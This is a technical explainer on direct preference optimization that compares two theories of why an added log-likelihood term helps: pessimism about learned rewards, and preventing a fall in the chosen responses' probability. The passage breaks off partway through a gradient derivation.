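# Why adding a log-likelihood term to direct preference optimization helps

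## DPO, the added likelihood term and the two explanations

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to human judgements about its answers. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a judge preferred. Developers usually apply DPO after pretraining on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses by maximizing their likelihood. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it.

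Plain DPO uses each pair of responses only as a comparison. Several later recipes add a term that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred response. Meta did this for Llama 3, and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) did it for mathematical and scientific reasoning. The reason this helps is not obvious, since DPO already pushes the model towards the preferred response. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the term keeps the model from relying too heavily on a reward learned from limited data. The other is that it stops the preferred response from becoming less probable during training, as often happens with DPO.

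### The DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). Pang and colleagues build their pairs from problems with known answers. One problem is to find how many clips a girl sells in total if she sells them to 48 friends in April and sells half as many in May. A worked solution that reaches 72 can be the chosen response, and one that reaches any other number can be the rejected response. In other datasets, a person or another language model chooses between the responses.

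DPO gets from choices to numbers through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

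The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

RLHF looks for the model that maximizes the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference model, even when moving further would increase the reward.

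This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved that equation for the reward instead. Apart from a rescaling constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward equals

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

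which is the implicit reward. The difference in brackets is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. The rescaling constant drops out when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Maximizing the probability of the judges' choices then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

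$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The argument of the sigmoid is thus $\beta$ times the difference between two log-ratios, one for each response. Each log-ratio compares the trained model with the reference model.

So DPO does learn a reward, a point Lambert says is often misunderstood in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. It doesn't need a separate reward network because the reward can be computed from the language model's probabilities.

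The DPO loss can fall whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 25 and lowers the rejected response's by 25. The gap between the log-ratios is then 50, the argument of the sigmoid is 5, and the loss is about 0.007. If the chosen response's log-probability instead falls by 10 and the rejected response's falls by 60, the gap is again 50 and the loss is the same. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers the limiting case, in which the rejected response's probability goes to zero and the loss keeps shrinking whatever the chosen response's probability is.

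Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta s\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad s = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

Each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal weight $\beta s$. The sigmoid factor $s$ starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 as the implicit reward favors the chosen response by a wider margin, and rises towards 1 as it favors the rejected response by a wider margin.

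### The added term

Pang and colleagues add the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen response, which gives the combined loss DPO+NLL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the likelihood term, and $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens (word fragments). Their procedure runs in rounds. In each round, they have the current model write solutions, pair the right ones with wrong ones, and train a new model on the pairs, using the previous round's model as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues had already advised likelihood training on chosen responses as a preparatory step when no SFT model was available to act as the reference. The added term continues this training alongside the preference loss.

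The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it becomes more negative with every token. The length-normalized version above uses the average per token, while the summed version adds $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ without dividing by length. For a response of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 1 is therefore 100 times as strong in the summed version as in the normalized one. The DPO term uses sums in both versions.

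What one needs is a measure that puts the two on the same scale. Let $c$ be the coefficient on the chosen response's summed log-likelihood: $\alpha/|y_w|$ in the normalized version, $\lambda$ in the summed one. The relative weight is $c$ divided by the weight that DPO's own gradient puts on the pair:

$$\rho = \frac{c}{\beta s}$$

With it the gradient of the combined loss takes a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = -\beta s\,\big[(1+\rho)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

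For a hypothetical pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens long, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (the values Pang and colleagues settled on for school mathematics), $c$ is $1/100 = 0.01$. At the start of training, $\beta s$ is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the relative weight is $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. The upward push on the chosen response is therefore 1.2 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

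The relative weight of the likelihood term depends heavily on the settings. A chosen response of 400 tokens lowers it to 0.05, and raising $\beta$ to 1 instead lowers it to 0.02. The same coefficient of 1 in the summed version would give 20, which is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a slight preference signal mixed in. The weight also changes during training. Once the implicit reward orders the pair well enough for $s$ to reach 0.05, the weight in the original example has grown from 0.2 to 2, so the likelihood term dominates on the pairs that DPO already orders well.

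Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the summed version with the coefficient $\eta\beta$, so $\beta$ cancels and the relative weight is $\eta/s$. They set $\eta = 0.005$, which gives a relative weight of 0.01 at the start, a twentieth of the figure in the worked example.

A paper's printed formula does not always show whether the experiments summed the log-likelihood over tokens or averaged it. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) prints the sum and uses coefficients up to 0.5, on the grounds that at 0.5 the likelihood term is about as large as the DPO loss when training begins. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the likelihood loss before weighting would have to be about 1.4. That is an ordinary value for a per-token average but far too small for a sum over a whole chat response. Most likely the code divides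 by length and the formula omits that step.

The recipes can also differ in their imitation target, the distribution of responses that the added term makes more likely. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the target can be any baseline distribution that the preference data represent well, such as the chosen responses or the initial model's responses. Liu and colleagues, like Pang and colleagues, used the chosen responses in their experiments.

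Pang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both abbreviate their methods to RPO. The first is *Iterative* RPO, short for Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, and the second is Regularized Preference Optimization. NVIDIA introduced a different kind of method, also called RPO, which *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) develops. It trains the implicit reward to match a separate reward model's estimate of how much better one response is than the other.

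### Four terms

Overoptimization occurs when a model's score on a learned reward rises while its outputs get worse by the true preference that the reward stands in for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, attribute it to the reward model being an imperfect proxy, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They use OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stand-in for the true preference, and count a model as overoptimized when GPT-4 judges its answers less favorably as its KL divergence from the reference model keeps growing.

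Coverage is how well the preference data represent the responses that a given policy would produce. A policy is any rule for producing responses, so a language model is one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a standard measure of coverage, which is the largest ratio between how often the policy does something and how often the data contain it. The ratio is infinite if the policy ever does something absent from the data. Data can therefore cover one good policy well while leaving most others uncovered.

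Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward function still compatible with the data. The pessimistic policy in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) maximizes its lowest reward over a confidence set, which is a set of reward functions that contains the true one with high probability. Suppose the data put response A's reward between 0.7 and 0.9 and response B's between 0.4 and 1.6. A pessimistic policy picks A because its lowest possible reward is higher, even though B has the higher midpoint.

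In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the chosen responses' average log-probability while the preference loss decreases. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

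### The two explanations

Liu and colleagues' pessimism explanation starts from errors in the learned reward. Because the set of pairs is finite, the learned reward can be too high by accident for responses unlike those in the data. In DPO the language model is both the reward and the optimal policy for that reward, so these errors directly raise the probability of bad responses. Liu and colleagues start from an algorithm that picks the best policy against an adversarially chosen reward function, and they prove that under certain conditions its solution also solves DPO with a likelihood term. On this account, the term helps by tying the model to responses that the data cover, where the learned reward is more reliable. They argue that the reference model alone does not do this, because $\beta$ changes the size of DPO's gradient on each pair, while the likelihood term changes its direction.

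The displacement explanation would hold even if every label were correct, because it does not depend on uncertainty about rewards. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and the two are often so similar that an update that lowers the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly worse than either. A likelihood term counteracts this by pushing the chosen response's probability up. Pang and colleagues suggest that the behaviour of the chosen response's probability may help explain their results, and Razin and colleagues give a theory of the drop in that probability that also covers losses with an added SFT term.

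Adding the log-likelihood term should make the chosen responses more probable, but that increase would not show that the displacement explanation is right. The term directly trains the model to raise this probability, so it should rise whatever the reason for any improvement in the answers. The same rise is also expected under the pessimism explanation. Liu and colleagues regard the fall in the chosen responses' probability under DPO as "the consequence of overoptimization". In their account, the model moves towards responses that maximize its faulty reward and away from the chosen ones. Correcting the overoptimization would then also reverse the fall.

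A toy case from Liu and colleagues shows how the two explanations overlap. There are three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data hold a single pair in which $a$ beats $b$. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero and $a$ has any probability above zero, so a model that puts 0.1 on $a$ and 0.9 on $c$ also minimizes it. Adding $-\log \pi(a)$ to the loss leaves only one solution, which puts all the probability on $a$. One can describe the added term as caution about $c$, which is absent from the data, or as a way to stop the probability of $a$ from falling from 0.45 to 0.1, but the resulting model is the same.

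A fall in chosen likelihood is not even a sure sign that something has gone wrong. Where SFT has already fitted the reference model to the chosen responses, those responses are roughly a sample from it, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio on them is then approximately a KL divergence with a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

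A KL divergence is never negative, so the average starts at zero and can only go down as the model moves away from its reference, whether the model is getting better or worse.

Two kinds of experiment could distinguish the explanations. The first tests each mechanism separately. One could protect the chosen response's probability without relying on pessimism about the reward, or apply pessimism without directly raising the chosen response's likelihood, and compare the benefits. The second changes the imitation target. If pessimism fully explains the benefit, imitating samples from the reference model should help about as much as imitating the chosen responses, provided that the data cover both equally well.

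## Theory: the added term as pessimism about learned rewards

The pessimism explanation comes from a derivation by Liu and colleagues that starts with an adversarial game between a policy and a reward function. The details of the derivation determine how large the likelihood term's coefficient should be and which responses the model may imitate.

Such a contest is useful because the KL-regularized solution is very sensitive to errors in the reward, since it multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model produces a certain group of responses once in 10,000 samples, none of which appear in the preference data. Suppose also that the true reward is 0 for every response, and that the learned reward is correct except on this group, where it is 1. The solution multiplies the group's probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and after rescaling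 the group makes up 69% of the model's output. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows more generally that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting.

### From a worst-case reward to a likelihood term

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function $r$ on the $N$ preference pairs, meaning the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Ordinary reward learning looks for the $r$ that minimizes it. Let $\mu$ be a distribution of responses, which Liu and colleagues call the baseline policy and which will turn out to be the imitation target. The value of a policy $\pi$ under $r$, measured against $\mu$, is

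$$V(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the averages also run over prompts. The policy they want solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \big\{\eta\, V(\pi,r) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\big\}$$

For each candidate policy, the inner minimization selects a reward function that makes the policy's lead over $\mu$ small and still fits the data. Contradicting the judges' choices raises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$, so the minimization does this only where it lowers $\eta V$ by more. Lowering the reward of a response absent from the data does not raise $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. When $\eta$ is near zero, the reward function is the one that fits the data best, and a larger $\eta$ allows it to depart further from the data.

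Subtracting the average reward of $\mu$ is necessary because the Bradley-Terry model determines only differences between rewards. Lowering every response's reward by 5 leaves the data loss unchanged, so without the subtraction the minimization could lower the policy's value without limit while making it no worse relative to other policies.

Earlier theory applied pessimism more directly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) subtracts from each response's learned reward an estimate of how wrong that reward could be. This estimate has a formula for linear reward models, but nobody has a reliable one for neural networks the size of a language model. The objective above doesn't need a separate estimate, because the minimization over $r$ already accounts for the uncertainty.

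It still looks hard to solve because a minimization is nested inside a maximization. We can swap the two if the set of reward functions is compact and the objective is convex-like in $r$, meaning that for any two reward functions in the set, some third one in the set gives a value no higher than the weighted average of their values, whatever the policy. The policy we get by minimizing over $r$ on the outside and maximizing over $\pi$ on the inside then also solves the original problem.

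The inner maximization is then the RLHF problem again, with a fixed reward. Its solution and its value are

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad \max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\} = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_r(x)]$$

where $Z_r(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Only the minimization over reward functions is left:

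$$\min_r\ \big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\big\}$$

Solving the formula for $\pi_r$ for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$, the same rearrangement that leads to DPO. On substitution the constant $\log Z_r$ cancels everywhere. It cancels in the data loss because only reward differences enter there, and in the other term because of the subtracted baseline. The data loss becomes the DPO loss. What remains of the value term is $-\eta\beta\log\pi_r$ on responses from $\mu$, plus a part containing only $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which training cannot change. The problem is now

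$$\min_\theta\ \big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\big\}$$

This is the summed version of DPO+NLL, with coefficient $\eta\beta$ and imitation target $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the distribution of chosen responses, the term requires almost no extra computation, because the DPO loss already uses their log-probabilities.

The algebra can make it hard to see why a penalty on rewards should turn into a reason to imitate. The link is an identity that holds for any reward function:

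$$\max_\pi V(\pi,r) = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_r) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The left side is the gain over $\mu$ that appears possible under the reward function. The right side is large when the best policy for that reward has taken probability away from the responses in $\mu$. In the example with the overrated group, suppose that $\mu$ contains none of that group. The best policy cuts the probability of every other response by a factor of 3.2, so the likelihood loss on $\mu$ rises by $\log 3.2$, about 1.16. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.116, which equals the apparent gain under the faulty reward. Penalizing the likelihood loss therefore penalizes reward functions under which large improvements appear possible, and the data loss determines which of those improvements have enough support to outweigh the penalty.

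### The same term in Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), reached the same form at about the same time by a slightly different route. They start with ordinary reward learning and add the value that the best policy would reach under the reward, $J^\star(r) = \max_\pi\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\}$. Since a constant added to all rewards would change this value and leave the data loss as it was, they fix the constant with a calibration distribution and consider only reward functions whose average over it is zero. Under that condition

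$$J^\star(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

with $\mu$ now standing for the calibration distribution. Adding $\eta J^\star(r)$ to the average data loss gives the DPO loss plus the same likelihood term as before. Calibration and baseline subtraction are two ways of removing the same undetermined constant.

Mei and colleagues also connect this soft pessimism to the usual definition, which uses a set of reward functions compatible with the data. They show that the VPO policy maximizes the lowest value a policy attains over the reward functions whose loss on the data is within some margin of the best achievable loss. The margin depends on $\eta$ and on the policy, and VPO does not require computing it.

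The calibration distribution can be chosen in different ways. If it consists of the chosen responses, the objective resembles DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues designed to stop DPO from lowering the probability of chosen responses. If it is the reference model, the added term becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which reverses the order of the two models in the RLHF penalty. The RLHF penalty is high when the trained model often writes things the reference model rarely would, while the reversed penalty is high when the trained model almost never writes things the reference model often would.

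The derivation so far assumes a fixed dataset, which reinforcement learning calls the offline setting. When training can collect new judgements as it goes (the online setting), Mei and colleagues subtract $\eta J^\star(r)$ instead of adding it. Reward learning then favors reward functions under which high values are possible, and the likelihood term changes sign and pushes the model away from the calibration distribution. This is optimism, the standard counterpart of pessimism in reinforcement learning. An overrated response is harmful in a finished model, but in online training it leads the model to try the response, and a judge's rating then corrects the error in the reward.

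### Three responses and one comparison

The effect is easy to calculate in the toy case from the previous section, where $a$ beats $b$ in the only pair and $c$ never appears. The reference model gives $a$ and $b$ the same probability, so the DPO loss reduces to $\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. The table shows the probabilities that four policies give to $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the likelihood loss before it is multiplied by its coefficient.

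| Policy | DPO loss | $-\log\pi(a)$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0 | 2.303 | 0.1 |

A policy can thus reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still be worse than the model it started from. The likelihood term separates (1, 0, 0) from (0.5, 0, 0.5) by its coefficient times 0.693. With $\eta = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is only about 0.00035, but the two policies have the same DPO loss, so the likelihood term alone determines which has the lower total loss.

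Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, again with $\beta = 0.1$. The best fit to the single comparison has $r(a)=1$ and $r(b)=0$, while $r(c)$ can take any value in that range because $c$ is unseen. If $r(c)=1$, the best policy writes $a$ 82% of the time and $c$ 18% of the time. If $r(c)=0$, it writes $a$ more than 99.9% of the time. The DPO loss is the same in both cases. The pessimistic objective with $a$ as its target decreases as $r(c)$ decreases, so minimizing it gives $r(c)=0$. With the online sign and a small $\eta$, the solution is $r(c)=1$. The model would then produce $c$ in 18% of its samples, and judges would soon mark it down.

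The displacement explanation also fits the example, though less naturally at (0.5, 0, 0.5) than at (0.1, 0, 0.9). At (0.5, 0, 0.5) the chosen response is slightly more probable than under the reference model, so no displacement has occurred by Razin and colleagues' definition. But probability has moved from $b$ to $c$ when it should have gone to $a$, and the remedy is the same.

The example also does not show that DPO would end at a bad solution. If every response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the DPO gradient would raise the score of $a$, lower that of $b$ and leave that of $c$ unchanged. The probability of $a$ would then go to 1 without any added term. Training can move towards $c$ only through some other effect, for instance if the responses share parameters, so that an update aimed at $a$ and $b$ also changes $c$. The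 displacement explanation addresses this effect, whereas the pessimism argument compares only the solutions of the two problems.

### The guarantee and its limits

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues bounds how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of any other policy $\pi$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of $\pi$, with no KL penalty. With $\eta$ and $\beta$ both proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the following holds with high probability:

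$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward allowed, $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of reward functions, and $C$ measures coverage. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all wrong reward functions, of a function's error in comparing $\pi$ with $\mu$ to its typical error on the pairs in the data. If the data cover $\pi$ and $\mu$ well, any reward function that is badly wrong about them also makes large errors on the data, so $C$ is small.

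The bound on the shortfall thus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many pairs halve it. Theorists call the condition partial coverage, because the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match. By contrast, Xiong and colleagues argue informally that plain DPO needs unlimited data covering all prompts and responses before it is sure to find the best policy.

If $\pi$ is the imitation target $\mu$ itself, $C$ compares $\mu$ with itself and is zero, so no coverage is needed. Given enough data, the learned policy is then at most slightly worse than $\mu$. This means the model is at least roughly as good as the chosen responses when they are the target, or as the reference model when the target is samples from it.

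The theorem has serious limits. It describes the exact solution of the optimization problem, but training takes a limited number of gradient steps on a network and stops before reaching that solution. The theorem also assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the set of reward functions contains the true one (realizability). Finally, exchanging minimization and maximization requires the convexity condition, which linear reward models satisfy but which nobody has verified for the rewards implicit in a language model.

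The constant $(1+e^R)^2$ makes the bound very large. It comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, where one response is so much better that judges almost always choose it, and their choices barely distinguish a large gap from a slightly larger one. A small $R$ would avoid this, but with $R=1$ judges could prefer the best response to the worst at most 73% of the time. Agreement of 99% needs an $R$ of about 4.6. With $R=5$, $C$ and $\iota$ set to 1, and the KL term ignored, the bound is about $27{,}300/\sqrt{N}$. No policy can fall short by more than 5 when rewards lie between 0 and 5, so the bound gives no information until $N$ passes roughly 30 million pairs. The larger of the two datasets that Liu and colleagues used has about 60,000 prompts.

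The VPO guarantee has the same rate and assumes that the reward is linear in a fixed set of features. Its constant also grows exponentially with a bound on the size of the reward's parameters. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the trained policy, which can't be checked in advance. This condition is more demanding than coverage of a single good policy, although the rate matches the standard result for offline reinforcement learning. A 2025 tutorial, Chi, Chen and Wei's *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, restates the result for cases where coverage is sufficient, and notes that many guarantees of this type rest on idealized assumptions that large-scale applications may not meet. Chi also co-authored the VPO paper, so the tutorial is not an independent check on it.

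Liu and colleagues extend their bound to new prompts, provided that none is much more common in use than in training. As evidence that their own tests meet this condition, they reduced the embeddings of training and benchmark prompts from 1,536 dimensions to two and found that the two sets overlapped. This evidence is weak, because sets that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in the original space.

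The theory can still be useful as an explanation, because bounds with enormous constants often describe the right tendency, and the derivation of the likelihood term doesn't depend on the size of those constants. But the theorem cannot show that pessimism accounts for the gains in an actual training run. That requires checking the explanation's predictions.

### Predictions

Under the pessimism explanation, the best $\eta$ shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows, because more data reduce uncertainty about the rewards. Both theorems use an $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Mei and colleagues write it as a coefficient of $\sqrt{N}$ on a loss summed over pairs, which is equivalent. The term's relative weight at the start of training is proportional to $\eta$, so it should halve when the number of pairs quadruples.

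One could test this by training on a sixteenth, a quarter and all of a dataset and tuning $\eta$ each time. The best values should be in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Each run would need the same number of gradient steps, since a longer run moves the model further from its reference whatever the amount of data. The displacement explanation does not predict this pattern, because more pairs of equally similar responses would not make their gradients less entangled.

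The settings published so far don't provide such a test. Liu and colleagues chose $\eta$ by performance on held-out data and used 0.005 for both of their datasets, one with about 60,000 prompts and the other with about 7,000 examples. The square-root rule alone would make $\eta$ nearly three times as large for the smaller dataset. But the two runs also used different base models and different kinds of data, and the theory gives $\eta$ only up to factors that nobody can measure. With $R=5$ and $\iota=1$, their formula gives about $9\times10^{-7}$ for the larger dataset, thousands of times below the value they used. A realistic $\iota$ for a network with billions of parameters would be far greater than 1, which would raise the predicted $\eta$.

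Another test is to change the text that the added term imitates. The preference data must cover the new text, meaning that the text resembles the responses that judges compared. Samples from the reference model should meet this condition when that model wrote the pairs, but may not when other models did. Ordinary pretraining text, which some RLHF recipes also imitate, generally would not meet it.

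The bound has the same form for two targets that the data cover equally well, but it guarantees better performance for the target with better responses. If chosen responses work better than reference samples, that is therefore consistent with pessimism, particularly if the chosen responses come from a much stronger model. If well-covered reference samples failed completely, that would be hard to reconcile with pessimism. It would suggest that the term helps because it raises the likelihood of the particular responses that DPO makes less likely.

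The explanations differ most clearly on the sign of the term's coefficient. If the term accounts for uncertainty, the coefficient should be positive on fixed data and can usefully be negative when the model is gathering data to explore. If the term prevents displacement, a negative coefficient on the chosen responses should do harm in either setting. The relative weight $\rho$ is then negative, so the upward push on the chosen response is weaker than the downward push on the rejected one, and on pairs where $\rho$ falls below $-1$ the gradient pushes the chosen response down as well.

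### What this implies for iterative training

Iterative RPO (Pang et al.) collects new pairs in every round, which looks like the online setting, yet it adds the likelihood term with a positive sign. From the VPO sign rule alone, one might conclude that the sign is wrong, or that the method's success counts against the pessimism explanation.

Unlike online VPO, in which Mei and colleagues keep every pair collected so far and measure the model against one fixed reference, Iterative RPO replaces both the pairs and the reference model in each round. One can therefore read each round as a separate offline problem, with a fixed dataset, a new reference model and that model's own correct solutions as the imitation target. The data cover this target by construction. On this reading, the positive sign follows from the theory, and the theorem applies to each round as far as its assumptions hold. The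 theorem does not cover how shortfalls add up over rounds, and Liu and colleagues leave the iterative case to future work.

Replacing the reference model also weakens the KL penalty. If round $t$ learns the reward $r_t$ and reaches the exact solution of its DPO problem, the model after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

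If each round uses the last round's model as the reference and the reward stays the same, four rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.025$. As Xiong and colleagues point out, each step stays close to the one before, but the accumulated rewards come to dominate, so such methods in effect optimize the reward with no KL penalty. A reward error that recurs in every round also accumulates, which is an argument for more pessimism.

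One argument against pessimism is that new data can correct old errors. Suppose the reward learned in the first round is too high for a kind of solution that usually ends in a wrong answer. The resulting model writes more of these solutions, the answer check marks them as wrong, and they enter the next dataset as rejected responses. Pessimism in the early rounds then protects against mistakes that the procedure would have found anyway, and it may keep the model from trying solutions it needs to learn about. In the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, the main model uses the best-fitting reward with no pessimism, and a second model explores unless the existing data already cover the good responses.

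The last round gets no such correction, because its model is the one people will use. If the likelihood term helps because rewards are uncertain, it should matter most in the last round, and a weaker or even negative coefficient in earlier rounds should do little damage and might help. The displacement explanation gives no reason to expect this, since a fall in the chosen responses' probability in an early round carries over into the next round's reference model. One could test this by training Iterative RPO with the term only in the last round and comparing the result with the usual procedure.

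## Theory: why chosen responses lose probability, and what the term changes

According to the displacement explanation, a single training step can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses while lowering the probability of both. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) work out when this happens in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and call the effect gradient entanglement.

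### The gradient condition

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response's log-probability. One gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on the DPO loss moves the parameters by $\epsilon\beta s\,(g_w-g_l)$. If the step is small, a response's log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement, so

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\epsilon\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

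$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\epsilon\beta s\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

In the first line, $\|g_w\|^2$ is the chosen response's gain from the push to raise its own probability, and $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is its loss from the push to lower the rejected response's probability. The inner product is large when the same parameter changes make both responses more probable. The chosen response becomes less probable whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\|g_w\|^2$. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, $\epsilon\beta s\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss on the pair goes down even when the chosen response becomes less probable.

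It helps to write the condition as a ratio:

$$\kappa=\frac{\langle g_w,g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2}=\cos\varphi\cdot\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

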